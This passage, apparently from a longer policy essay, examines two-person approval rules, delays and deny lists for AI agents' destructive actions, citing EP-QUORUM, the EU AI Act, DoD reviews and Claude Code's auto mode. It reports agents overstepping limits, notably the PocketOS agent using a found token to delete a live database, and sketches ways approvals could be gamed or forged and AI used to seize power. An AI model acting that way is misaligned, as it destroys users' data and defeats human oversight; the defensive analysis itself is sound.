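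The fourth condition is that the harder procedure must affect what people do. Legislators sometimes pass a popular law expecting the courts to strike it down, in which case they don't care what the courts require. A procedure also has no effect if people can avoid it. In 2000 the Supreme Court stopped Indianapolis from running police checkpoints to look for drugs, because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. Dissenting justices observed that the same checkpoints might have been lawful if the city had stated a different purpose. Requiring a written justification is just as weak if engineers can copy last month's or have a language model write it.

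People also need to know that following the harder procedure will usually get them a fair hearing. After the Supreme Court struck down a law against indecent material online in 1997, Congress wrote a narrower one that tried to meet each of the Court's criticisms. The Court kept that law blocked too, and Justice Stephen Breyer asked in dissent, "What else was Congress supposed to do?" Engineers who follow every step and still get an unexplained refusal will have little reason to use the procedure next time.

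### Discouraging requests and checking them

Most procedures in hospitals, banks and missile bases exist to catch errors. Stephenson accepts that procedures do this, but he treats the effect of their cost separately. He writes that if only cost mattered, burning money or buying food for starving children would work as well as a hearing.

The two effects help against different problems:

| What is wrong with the request | A cost to the requester | A second person who checks |
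|---|---|---|
| The engineer undervalues the records | Discourages the request unless the benefit is large | Helps if the second person knows what the records are worth |
| The engineer has named the wrong database | Helps only if preparing the request exposes the mistake | Often catches it by looking at the target |
| The engineer wants revenge | Discourages only the half-hearted | Helps if the second person sees through the stated reason |
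| A thief is using the engineer's account | Does little, because the thief spends the engineer's time and budget | Helps if the second person contacts the engineer another way |

A procedure that is good at discouraging weak requests may be bad at catching mistakes, or the reverse. To discourage weak requests, the company should put the burden on the requester, and it doesn't need a reviewer. To catch mistakes, it needs a well-informed, attentive reviewer, and it should make asking easy. If asking is unpleasant, an engineer who is only slightly unsure about a command may run it without asking.

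Long justifications can take the engineer an afternoon to write, which the company pays for, and tire the reviewer, who might have noticed the wrong database in a two-line request. The company would do better to charge the team's budget and send the reviewer only the exact command, a list of what it would delete and a short reason.

The only purpose of nurses' double checks is to catch errors. Nobody suspects the nurse of wanting to give the wrong dose, so making the check more burdensome would only delay the patient's medicine. Britain's two-day wait for GAP insurance probably worked more through inconvenience, which put off customers who barely wanted it, than by catching errors.

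### Unequal resources and false legitimacy

One objection is that a procedure favors people with money, staff and time. Stephenson acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that compensation for land is a small expense for the federal government but a serious one for many towns, and that governments may raise the money from groups with little political power.

Unequal resources can produce both kinds of error. In the earlier example, suppose the extra cost of 5 feels like only 0.5 to a rich team and like 10 to a poor one. The rich team will go ahead with the request worth 2, although it does more harm than good, and the poor team will give up the request worth 8, which would have been worthwhile. A company can reduce the problem by charging a share of each team's budget instead of a fixed sum, or by using a delay, which money can't shorten. A delay doesn't remove the problem entirely,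 because it is harder on a team with an urgent deadline. Direct review has a similar bias, since a well-staffed team can write a more persuasive case.

A procedure can also make a wrong action look legitimate. Once a team has held the meetings and collected the signatures, other people may feel they have no right to object. Coenen similarly concedes that a court will find it awkward to strike down a law because of its content if the legislature has just reconsidered it at the court's invitation. Some scholars also worry that judges will ask for a second look when they ought to forbid something outright. Coenen replies that judges still issue plenty of outright prohibitions, and that a second look may protect a right they would otherwise have left unprotected. He admits that it is hard to know which effect is larger.

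A company's best safeguard is to treat an approval as a record of who decided and why, and to keep investigating bad outcomes even when everyone followed the rules. The people who approved an action should expect to explain their decision.

### Actions that should have no price

The deepest objection is moral, because many people think rights exist precisely so that others can't override them whenever they want to badly enough. In 1943, the Supreme Court described the purpose of constitutional rights as placing certain subjects "beyond the reach of majorities and officials". Stephenson instead compares his proposal to "efficient breaches" of contract, which are worthwhile because the person who breaks the contract gains more than the other side loses.

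Stephenson would reply that almost everyone accepts some weighing in extreme cases. If a court knew for certain that a racist speech would start a riot and kill hundreds of people, few would say that the speaker must be allowed to continue. This is a good argument against treating every right as absolute, but it doesn't show that a strong enough desire should be sufficient to permit any action. Stephenson also acknowledges an important difference from contracts. Damages for breaking a contract go to the other party, whereas the people harmed by a law receive nothing from the months legislators spend getting it passed.

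Requiring consent from the people who would bear the loss avoids this problem, as the US Constitution does by requiring a state's consent before it can lose its equal vote in the Senate. But getting consent is often impractical when an action affects thousands of customers.

Coenen doesn't want second looks to replace every prohibition either, and accepts that firm bans, such as those on racially segregated schools and teacher-led prayer, still apply in many settings. Even someone who rejects absolute rights has reason to want a few bans. If an action is hardly ever justified, most of the people who persist through a hard procedure will be hostile or mistaken. If the possible harm is enormous, one wrong approval could outweigh all the good the procedure allows.

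A list of such bans should be short and specific, because each one will eventually block something worthwhile. The company should ban the destruction of records that a court has ordered it to keep, because only the court, and no number of approvers inside the company, can release it from the order. It shouldn't ban the deletion of its own database and backups, which is sometimes the right thing to do.

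## Existing multi-approver rules for AI agents

Few published rules require more than one person to approve what an AI system does. The European Union has adopted one for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, and the US Defense Department has one for new autonomous weapons. The company EMILIA Protocol has drafted a technical standard that would let any organization require k of n designated people to approve an agent's action. Most approval tools on the market require only one person's approval and add a list of actions the agent may not take.

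### A deletion under EP-QUORUM

The draft standard is Schrock's *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (2026). Suppose the company in the running example adopts it for deleting its database and backups. The company first writes a policy that names three possible approvers and their roles: the manager who owns the data, the head of the database team and a security officer. Any two of them must sign. A deletion would then go as follows:

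1. The agent proposes an exact command. Software turns the command into a *hash*, a short string that works like a fingerprint, because changing a single character of the command gives a different hash.
2. Each approver gets a separate one-time request and signs it on a personal device, such as a phone, after unlocking the device. The signature covers the hash of the command and a hash of the policy, so nobody can reuse it for another command or under a looser policy.
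3. The server that collects the signatures checks each one as it arrives and rejects any that break the rules.
4. The system that would carry out the deletion repeats all the checks, in case someone has tampered with the collecting server. It runs the command only if every check passes.

The last step is what the draft calls the gate. It would stop a number of obvious tricks:

| Attempt | Why the gate refuses |
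|---|---|
| The engineer who requested the deletion signs as one of the two approvers | Approvers must be different people from the requester and from each other |
| Someone has enrolled under two names with the same phone | Each signature must come from a different key |
| An approver's signature was for deleting the test copy | The hashes don't match |
| A senior manager who isn't on the list signs | The person and role must both be on the list |
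| The second approver signs an hour after the first | The signatures are too far apart |
| Part of the policy is missing or unreadable | Anything the gate can't interpret counts as a failure |

The company can also fix the order in which people sign. Under a two-of-three rule, only the first two people on the list can then meet the requirement. The third can sign after them but can't replace either one, so if either is absent, the deletion can't go ahead. A company that wants substitutes should let any two of the three sign in any order.

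An approver can also sign a refusal, which nobody can later turn into an approval. This would help when engineers take a bad request to new approvers after each refusal, because evidence of the first refusal remains. But the draft leaves the company to decide how much one refusal should count when two other people have approved.

### Proving who signed first

The order of approvals matters if, for example, the security officer is supposed to sign only after the data owner has agreed. In earlier versions of the draft, the form that the security officer signed included a hash of the form that the owner signed, which was meant to prove the order.

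That hash covered the contents of the owner's form but not the owner's signature, so anyone could fill in both forms in advance, have the security officer sign first and the owner second, and present them in the expected order. Both signatures would be genuine and the hashes would match. In the September 2026 version, the security officer signs a hash of the owner's completed form, including the owner's signature. Nobody can calculate that hash until the owner has signed, so the security officer must sign second, unless somebody can forge signatures or break the hash function.

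A company can't fix old approvals by relabelling them, so the approvers have to sign again. Schrock doesn't claim to have formally proved that the new method works. Three programs in different programming languages must return the same result on a shared set of test cases, but the same team maintains all three and could have made the same mistake in each.

The new link also doesn't show that the security officer looked at the owner's approval. For high-value actions, Schrock recommends showing each approver what the earlier ones decided, partly because a dishonest server could give each approver a different description of the same command. But the second approver should examine the command before seeing what the first one decided, as with the nurses' double checks.

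### Fifteen minutes at most

The draft sets a default window of 900 seconds, or 15 minutes, as the longest time allowed between the first signature and any later one. This is not a waiting period, so two approvers could sign within seconds of each other and the deletion could follow immediately. The window is meant to limit how long an attacker who already has one approval can spend trying to get the other.

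If anything, a short window encourages haste. If two approvers each signed at a random moment in an eight-hour day, their signatures would fall within 15 minutes of each other only about 6% of the time. Somebody would usually have to arrange for them to sign together, when they are likely to talk to each other and be in the same hurry. The company can choose a longer window, but it would need a separate timelock to delay the deletion by a day. The gate also relies on the times written in the signed forms, which someone could backdate, so the company needs its own trusted clock to tell whether an approval is recent.

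### What signatures can't prevent

Schrock acknowledges that the method doesn't stop two approvers who conspire, or someone who threatens both of them. It also doesn't stop one person who has enrolled under two names with two devices. Preventing that depends on how carefully the company checks people when they enroll. In these cases the signatures only record whose keys approved the deletion, which may deter some people.

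The method also can't make approvers read what they sign. Schrock warns that adding signers can make matters worse because it may leave nobody feeling responsible for the decision, so the draft restricts the rule to rare, grave actions. It recommends recording when each approver opened the request and when they signed. A signature two seconds after opening suggests that the approver didn't review the request. However, these records come from the operator's own server, so they are weaker evidence than the signatures.

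The approver's phone signs a hash that people can't read, so the approver relies on other software to show the command correctly. The thieves who robbed Bybit exploited this kind of reliance. The agent must also have no credential that would let it bypass the approval step.

EP-QUORUM is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not endorsed it or assigned it to a publication route, so it is still far from being an accepted standard. The September version expires on March 10, 2027 unless the author replaces it. The draft is useful mainly as a detailed list of what a two-person rule for agents has to check.

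### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on camera footage with a list of wanted people. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule doesn't apply to systems that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, as when someone unlocks a phone.

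Suppose a system scans 100,000 faces and wrongly matches 100 of them (0.1%). If a human checker would wrongly confirm a fifth of those matches, one checker leaves 20 people falsely identified and two independent checkers leave four. If the second checker simply repeats the first's judgement in 30% of cases and judges independently in the rest, about nine people remain. The word "separately" is therefore important, but even checkers who never speak to each other may both be fooled by a close resemblance, because they are looking at the same two pictures.

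The Act's preamble makes the rule fairly easy to meet. The two people can work for the same organization, one of them can be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log their separate checks automatically. The Act also makes a large exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which need not follow the rule where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can be particularly harmful because it can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

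The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to December 2, 2027. Article 14 also requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard its output or stop the system. The Act thus makes it harder to act on a match than to ignore one, which is sensible when a wrong match can lead to someone being detained.

### Senior reviews of autonomous weapons

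The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires several approvals for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Unless a weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before development and again before deployment, according to DoD ManTech. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before deployment.

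These officials approve a type of weapon but do not review each attack. This is almost the reverse of the Minuteman system, where at least four officers take part in every launch. Advance review suits weapons that must react faster than people can confer, but the reviewers can't foresee every situation in which somebody will use them. The company in the running example would follow the same approach if three executives approved an agent that can delete databases and nobody then reviewed its deletions.

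According to DefenseScoop (2023), the exempt weapons include operator-supervised systems that strike objects such as incoming missiles to protect bases and the people in them from sudden or overwhelming attacks. Systems that defend vehicles with people on board are also exempt. Breaking Defense reports that the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review, but not the legal review, "in cases of urgent military need". One person can therefore set aside a three-person rule in an emergency. Arbitrum's constitution instead requires more signatures for an action that skips the usual delay.

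It is unclear whether the reviews have ever stopped a dangerous weapon. The Pentagon once indicated that no weapon had been required to undergo one. Breaking Defense concluded that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or all those that met them had received waivers. The department's later statements were more ambiguous, and DefenseScoop (2026) found it largely unwilling to discuss how it applies the directive.

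The reviews may also have changed since the 2023 edition. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive. The aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defense secretary a week later, Gallego (2026) objected to any revision that would shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

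The directive's definitions determine which weapons need a review, so a new definition could weaken the reviews without abolishing them. Ecuador's courts faced the same problem when they had to decide which amendment procedure applied. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the definitions rather than changing them wholesale.

### Reviewers in cloud guidance

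Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises customers in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* to match approval to risk. An agent can read data without approval and needs one reviewer for low-risk changes. Financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which can mean one reviewer, several reviewers, or confirmation through a separate channel. A company could therefore follow this advice and still let one person approve the deletion of its database and all the backups.

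AWS advises that fixed rules should decide how risky an action is, because a language model that reads the same material as the agent might be misled by the same hidden instructions. For example, an email could contain text that causes the agent to delete a database and the model to classify the deletion as low-risk. AWS allows a model's assessment as an extra input if fixed rules check it again.

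AWS also describes how to pause an agent for approval. The software running the task stops and sends a token to an approval application, which shows a reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning and the likely consequences. The task continues only after the application returns the token with an approval. If nobody responds in time, the request can go to another reviewer, and if no approval comes, the system normally blocks the action.

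A reviewer can also approve a pattern of actions once and let later actions that match it through automatically. AWS advises limiting each approval to a specific command or resource and excluding high-risk actions or asking for regular reconfirmation. Otherwise, approving the deletion of one temporary file could allow the agent to delete anything.

A second page, AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts actions into three groups by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, takes medium-risk actions while keeping an operator informed, and needs explicit human approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. Keeping an operator informed is a weaker safeguard than a timelock, because the action may finish before the operator reads the message.

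Singapore's official framework for AI agents likewise concentrates on when to ask a human, calling for approval at points such as high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behavior by the agent. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, similarly asked a single user to confirm actions with real-world effects and required that user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email. It declined some high-risk tasks entirely.

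Many experts also recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, which makes sense for frequent, similar tasks. But an agent that has made 1,000 routine changes without a mistake could still have an error rate of about 0.3%, and the company can infer very little from that record about how it would handle an unusual order to destroy everything. The company also can't build up a long record for an action it takes once every few years.

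### Soft and hard denies in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions, has a built-in clear-statement rule. If the company puts an action on a "soft deny" list, the model blocks it unless the user has asked for that exact action. A general request such as "clean up the repo" is not enough, according to a copy of the documentation on Arantic Docs.

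The automated check should never approve actions on a "hard deny" list, even if the user asks. Anthropic's example is sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. The user can still switch from auto mode to another mode or run the command personally.

The firmest restriction is a deny rule in settings that the organization manages. Anthropic states that this rule blocks an action before it reaches the automated check and that users can't override the rule. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, deny rules apply even in the mode that skips ordinary permission checks.

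| Setting | What lets the action go ahead | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Soft deny | The user's specific request for that action | Clear-statement rule |
| Hard deny | The user leaves auto mode or runs the command personally | A fixed limit that applies only within auto mode |
| Managed deny rule | A change to the organization's settings | A fixed limit on users of the agent |

None of these settings requires a second person's approval. A company that wants two people to approve a database deletion could use a managed rule to stop Claude Code from running it, and send the request to a separate system that collects the approvals. A soft deny would not be reliable for this, because a developer can add an exception that overrides it.

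The automated check prevents some sweeping actions that nobody requested. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop programs running across about 2,000 groups of software and prepared deletions that would have destroyed ongoing training work on hundreds of processors. The check flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, Claude was supposed to set up read-only access to billing records but tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account.

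After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it leaves the decision to the user just after repeated blocks. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers suggests that the user may be a poor safeguard. A better fallback for a grave action would be to leave it blocked and ask somebody outside the session.

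### Amazon's reviews

News reports in March 2026 suggested that Amazon had begun requiring a second approval for some AI-assisted changes. After outages on its shopping site, a senior executive, Dave Treadwell, reportedly wrote in an email that senior engineers would have to sign off on these changes (Fortune, 2026). Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false, that only one of the recent incidents had involved an AI tool, and that none had involved code written by AI.

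Amazon may have had a broader rule. NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" that required engineers to document each change to 335 critical systems and get two reviews before releasing it. This doesn't necessarily contradict Amazon's denial, because the reported rule applied whether or not anyone had used AI.

The evidence of a second check is firmer at AWS. In December 2025, an incident there interrupted a customer cost-tracking tool in one region. The Financial Times blamed an AI coding agent called Kiro. Although Amazon blamed an engineer's misconfigured permissions, it added mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The Stack pointed out that AWS had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the review covered access for agents. If an engineer needs a colleague's approval for access but can then let an agent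 use it freely, no colleague has reviewed what the agent does.

The shopping-site incident also involved a mistake that a second reviewer might miss. Amazon said that an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A reviewer who consulted the same wiki or asked the same tool could easily have agreed with the engineer. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have needed to check the current state of the system itself.

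### Deals between organizations' agents

When agents from two organizations make a deal, neither organization can impose an approval rule on both. One answer is a *clearance period*, during which the deal is not yet final. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest that organizations agree in advance on cancellation periods for high-value commitments, who settles disputes and what evidence counts. They also recommend that an agent get explicit approval from its principal before it commits to anything irreversible or very valuable.

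Suppose the company's purchasing agent signs a ten-year contract with a storage supplier's agent after the supplier's agent falsely claims that another customer is about to take the last of the space. During a three-day clearance period, an employee could discover the lie and cancel the contract, whereas otherwise the company might have to sue. But as Reid and colleagues note, people can contest or unwind such a deal only at human speed, and in three days the two agents could make thousands of further deals that depend on the first.

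*RAILS* (2026) proposes software for a similar delay. The two sides sign a contract, then an agent does the work and submits evidence, and the system checks the evidence and orders payment. The settlement stays provisional until it meets agreed rules for becoming final. This delay protects the buyer's money, but it comes after the agent has done the work. If the company's agent paid another firm's agent to erase old archives and it erased the wrong ones, the company could dispute the bill but couldn't get the records back.

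A right to cancel can also be abused. A buyer's agent could reserve goods from ten suppliers, wait to see which prices fall, and cancel nine of the orders at the last moment. A small cancellation fee would discourage this, though it should not apply when a person cancels because of fraud. The two organizations also have to agree on the cancellation period beforehand. This is difficult on the open internet, where an agent may be dealing with a stranger and no authority can enforce common rules.

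### Developers' published principles

AI companies publish principles for how their models should behave, and these could in theory contain a two-person rule. OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganized in October 2026, sets firm boundaries and otherwise treats people's instructions as usually the clearest guide to what they value. Microsoft's September draft code of conduct puts human control ahead of finishing a task and requires models to accept being shut down.

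Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude combines a few absolute limits with different degrees of trust in Anthropic, businesses that build on the model, and users. Claude should take special care before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. If another agent relays an approval that it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that somebody approved. None of these provisions in the three documents requires two people to agree before an action is taken.

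Layers of permission differ from a two-person rule, though they can look like one. When a business allows its users to turn on some behavior that Claude would otherwise avoid, both the business and the user have agreed to it. But the business approves a whole class of actions in advance, and nobody there examines the particular action the user wants.

A company could write a two-person rule into its agent's instructions. The agent would then have to judge from messages whether two people had really agreed, and an intruder who could send it messages might fake both approvals. EP-QUORUM proposes having separate software check signatures, which would be much harder to fool in this way.

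## Whether sweeping AI agent actions should need several people or a delay

Hardly any organization makes two people approve what its agents do, so the case for such a rule has to rest on argument and on evidence from other fields. The argument has five premises:

1. Some actions by AI agents are too grave to follow from one person's instruction.
2. Some of those actions are sometimes right.
3. Reasonably independent approvers or watchers are available.
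4. They catch errors that the first person misses.
5. The cost of waiting for them is bearable.

A company should put an action under a heightened procedure if all five conditions hold. If the first fails, one instruction is enough, and if the second fails, a ban is better. If the third or fourth fails, extra signatures are a formality. If the fifth fails, someone has to be able to act alone.

### Testing the premises

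One objection to the first premise is that engineers have always been able to delete databases, and an agent shouldn't need more permission than the engineer it works for. This is partly right. The rule should apply to the action, so an engineer who types the command by hand should need the same second approval. But agents make the problem worse. An engineer who wanted every backup destroyed often had to ask a colleague with the right access, and the colleague might have asked why. An agent with wide access removes that unplanned check. It can also introduce mistakes between the instruction and the action. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post from the cloud provider Railway, Abdelwahab observes that people who run a command know why they are running it, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that "can drift".

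The second premise holds for deletion, since companies close and courts order them to destroy records. A skeptic could answer that an agent never needs to do the deleting, because the company could ban its agents from destroying backups and have a person do it by hand on the rare occasions when it is right. This would add little work, and many companies should consider it, but the two-person rule would then have to apply to that person.

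Large organizations can usually satisfy the third premise if they choose approvers carefully. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard for protecting AI models from sophisticated attackers, recommends dual authorization partly because private companies can vet their staff only so well. At least one of the two people authorizing an operation on a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) must be a designated custodian.

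The fourth premise has the weakest support, because nobody has tested how well people judge rare, grave requests from agents. But the premise doesn't have to be very strong. Suppose a company gets three requests a year to destroy a database and all its backups, and one request in 100 is bad. A second approver who catches only a third of the bad ones, about what the second nurse added in Westbrook's simulation, would prevent one wrongful deletion every 100 years on average. If such a deletion would cost $10 million, the check is worth $100,000 a year, and reviewing three requests takes a few hours.

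The fifth premise varies most from case to case. Railway holds deleted storage volumes for 48 hours before erasing them. In the support thread *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, one customer complained that the old volume still counted toward a resource limit, so a replacement service wouldn't start. The customer couldn't force the deletion, and according to another thread, *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), not even Railway's staff can shorten the window. This is annoying for customers in a hurry, but it also prevents a thief from persuading the support desk to skip the wait.

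### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The PocketOS deletion is a good test of these rules because the cloud provider has published its own account. On April 24, 2026, PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was working on a test version of the software when it ran into a problem with a credential. In an unrelated file it found a token, a digital key to PocketOS's account at Railway, and used it to delete the live database's storage volume.

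Farrant (2026) writes in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that nobody had asked for a deletion and that the agent had disregarded a rule against destructive commands without explicit approval. According to ICAEW, a British accountancy body, the founder, Jer Crane, was monitoring the agent at the time but could do nothing, which shows that monitoring doesn't help when there is no time to react.

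Railway already had a 48-hour window for volumes that people deleted through its website. Its API, the interface that other programs use, deleted volumes immediately, so the delay didn't cover programs, which act faster than people. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had lost a volume, and a Railway employee replied in the thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway recovered the data and extended the window to the API. It keeps off-site disaster backups for all customers, although PocketOS's backups had looked unavailable after the deletion.

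Several safeguards might have changed the outcome:

| Safeguard | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A clear-statement rule in the agent's instructions | PocketOS had one, and the agent deleted the data anyway |
| A clear-statement rule enforced by Railway's software | No deletion, because no person had asked for one |
| A second approver, enforced by Railway's software | No deletion, unless both people approved without looking |
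| A token that worked only for the test version | No deletion |
| A 48-hour recovery window | A deletion and a short outage, but no lost data |
| A ban on deleting live databases | No deletion, even on the day the company closes |

One person's real consent, which was missing in this case, would have been enough without a second approver. Abdelwahab notes that Railway already offered narrower tokens, but that its setup made the broadest one the easiest to choose.

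Recoverable deletion would probably have served PocketOS better than a second approver. An approver has to foresee the harm, and this request would presumably have arrived as a small step in repairing a test system, the kind of prompt that most of Anthropic's testers approved. With a recovery window, somebody could have investigated after customers couldn't find their bookings, and then cancelled the deletion. Railway freezes a volume that is waiting for deletion, so the service would still have stopped, but for minutes or perhaps an hour instead of more than 30 hours.

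For data that people rarely use, however, an approver who checks the target is much better than a short recovery window. If staff open an archive once every 90 days, there is only about a 2% chance that they will open it during a given two-day window, so the approver is the better choice unless the company makes the window at least 90 days. A recovery window also doesn't help with actions that can't be reversed, such as sending customers' records to a stranger. A company should protect all its backups with both a second approver and a long window, since the two fail for different reasons.

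### Users with nobody to ask

A person who uses an agent to manage personal email and photographs has no second principal to approve its actions. Requiring such users to nominate one could be harmful, because the obvious choice may be a controlling partner. The provider could act as the second approver, but few people would want a company to decide whether they can close their own account.

A delay doesn't require a second person. The agent schedules the action, notifies the user, and cancels the action unless the user confirms it two days later. This doesn't help much against coercion by someone who lives with the user.

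The notice must go somewhere the agent can't reach. Railway emails the workspace's administrators a link for cancelling a deletion, according to the thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. This works well for a firm with several administrators, but a lone user's agent may also sort the inbox and could file the warning where the user won't see it. A text message to the user's phone would be safer.

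### Sweeping actions in small pieces

If one instruction can delete up to 5% of the records, 20 instructions can delete all of them. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) treats this as a general flaw in checking one action at a time, because a series of permitted steps can break a rule about the whole. It also proves that, for some rules, checking a whole run of the agent is not enough, because two runs that each comply can break the rule together. A monitor that examines runs separately and never flags a compliant one will miss every such case. For example, if one agent publishes clinic visits by time without names, and another publishes the names of people with appointments at those times, anyone who has both lists knows who went to which clinic.

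An AI agent can take sweeping action without anyone intending it. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that, while recovering from an error, uses a permitted tool on every account instead of just one. Each call passes its individual check, so the paper proposes comparing every new subgoal with the task that the principal originally authorized. *Bounded Agents* (2026) suggests prohibiting dangerous combinations of actions across a session, so an agent that has read confidential documents could lose the ability to email outsiders. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend limiting total damage with nested restrictions such as sandboxes, rate limits and budget caps.

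A running total is probably the most practical of these for deletions. The company could require a second approver whenever deletions over the past 30 days would exceed 5% of the records, whoever ordered them. The total has to carry over between sessions, or an agent could reset it by starting a new one. A saboteur could still delete 4% every 31 days, but would need about two years to finish. The company may have to build the counter itself, since Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on combined actions as one of the two main gaps in current systems.

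### One summary for all the approvers

People who approve an agent's request will often read a summary written by an AI model, perhaps by the agent itself. Suppose the summary is misleading for 20% of bad requests, and that anyone who relies on a misleading summary approves. In all other cases, each approver wrongly approves 10% of bad requests, independently of the other. Two approvers who both rely on the summary let through 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.8% of bad requests, and adding more approvers who rely on it can't bring this below 20%. If one of the two checks the command and its target instead of the summary, the rate falls to 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 2.8%.

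This objection is therefore fairly easy to answer. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, should list what the command would affect, and at least one approver should work from that list. Sienicki and Sienicki state the general principle that graver actions need stronger authorization "with fewer shared failure modes", which more signatures alone don't guarantee.

Approvers should also give little weight to the agent's stated reasons. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote a fluent confession that it had guessed instead of checking. Live Science warns against taking this as a sign that the agent understood its mistake, since a model produces text from patterns and may just be responding to an upset user. An agent can write an equally fluent justification before it deletes something.

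### Requests that cost nothing to write

Stephenson's argument for harder procedures depended on the effort they demand of the requester, but an agent can do nearly all of that work. It can write ten pages of justification in a minute, fill in every form and send each approver reminders until they answer. A requirement that used to discourage an engineer who barely wanted the deletion no longer does.

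The ease with which agents can make requests also wears down the people who check them. A person who takes a refused request to new approvers may soon give up, but an agent could try 100 pairs. If each pair independently approves 1% of bad requests, the agent has a 63% chance of getting a bad request approved. Even honest agents could send enough requests to cause approval fatigue.

Human attention and elapsed time remain scarce, so the company should build the procedure from them. It could require the engineer who wants the deletion to explain it to the approver in a five-minute call, with no agent drafting the answers. It could also limit each engineer to a few grave requests a year. Better paperwork doesn't shorten a day's wait. Waiting doesn't bother an agent, but it may bother the person who wants the result, and it gives others a chance to notice.

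### Emergencies and vetoes

If stopping a cyberattack requires two approvals, the attacker can keep copying files from the company's network while a manager looks for a second approver. Under NIST's control on dual authorization, which the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* reproduces, organizations should consider the risk of this delay where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response.

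For military systems, an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point recommends pausing for a limited time before any high-stakes action and aborting if the authority to proceed hasn't arrived. That default is sensible for a strike, because commanders can usually order it later. In network defence, however, doing nothing is often harmful, so the company should give one person, or the agent itself, advance permission for a few protective steps, such as disconnecting machines and freezing payments. Each step should be reversible and should expire within hours unless a second person renews it. An intruder who fakes an emergency could then use these permissions to disrupt the business, but not to erase or steal anything.

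An approver whose signature is compulsory can also hold out for concessions. Accepting approval from any two of three people makes this harder, as does requiring written reasons for a refusal. Vetoes held by outsiders are a bigger worry, because a provider that had to approve its customers' large transfers could delay those of a customer it competes with, and that customer might never learn why.

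### Enforcement inside or outside the model

PocketOS had put its rule in the agent's instructions. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) argues that software should check each action against fixed rules before it happens, and describes the gap between what agents can do and what they should do as a problem of authorization, not alignment. Surapani and colleagues similarly advise against treating the model that plans the work as a trusted decision-maker. The Modern War Institute's article recommends keeping the model's own safeguards as a first layer but placing the binding check where an adversary's arguments can't influence it, preferably anchored in hardware.

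This is clearly right for a rule about numbers of people or hours. Counting two valid signatures takes no judgment, and a clever message can't change the count. Railway's window works this way. Abdelwahab shows a simplified version of the code, in which a deletion request starts a scheduled job that delays by default.

The PocketOS deletion seems to me a failure of alignment as well as authorization. Better authorization would have prevented it, but an agent that uses a key it found in an unrelated file is a problem in itself, and sooner or later such an agent will find a route that nobody thought to guard. Fixed rules also miss grave actions that nobody foresaw when writing them, which a model might recognize from context. The company can use both fixed rules and the model's judgment if the model may send an ordinary-looking action for extra approval but may never waive an approval that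 the software requires.

### Uses of AI that could help someone seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) proposes requiring several people for uses of AI that could help one person or a small group take control of a country.

One argument for requiring several people to approve an AI agent's sweeping actions starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. Sufficiently capable AI systems could replace these people and obey one leader. A few executives or officials might keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for weapons design, hacking or political strategy. Somebody could also train a model to have a secret loyalty, which it might then pass on to the models it helps build. Requiring several approvers would deliberately restore some of the check that used to come from needing other people's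 help.

GARP, an association of risk managers, argues in an August 2026 commentary that a dictatorship can keep a human in command of every AI system, and that the danger is then that the system obeys "too well". Having a human approve each action is therefore not enough if the same person approves all of them.

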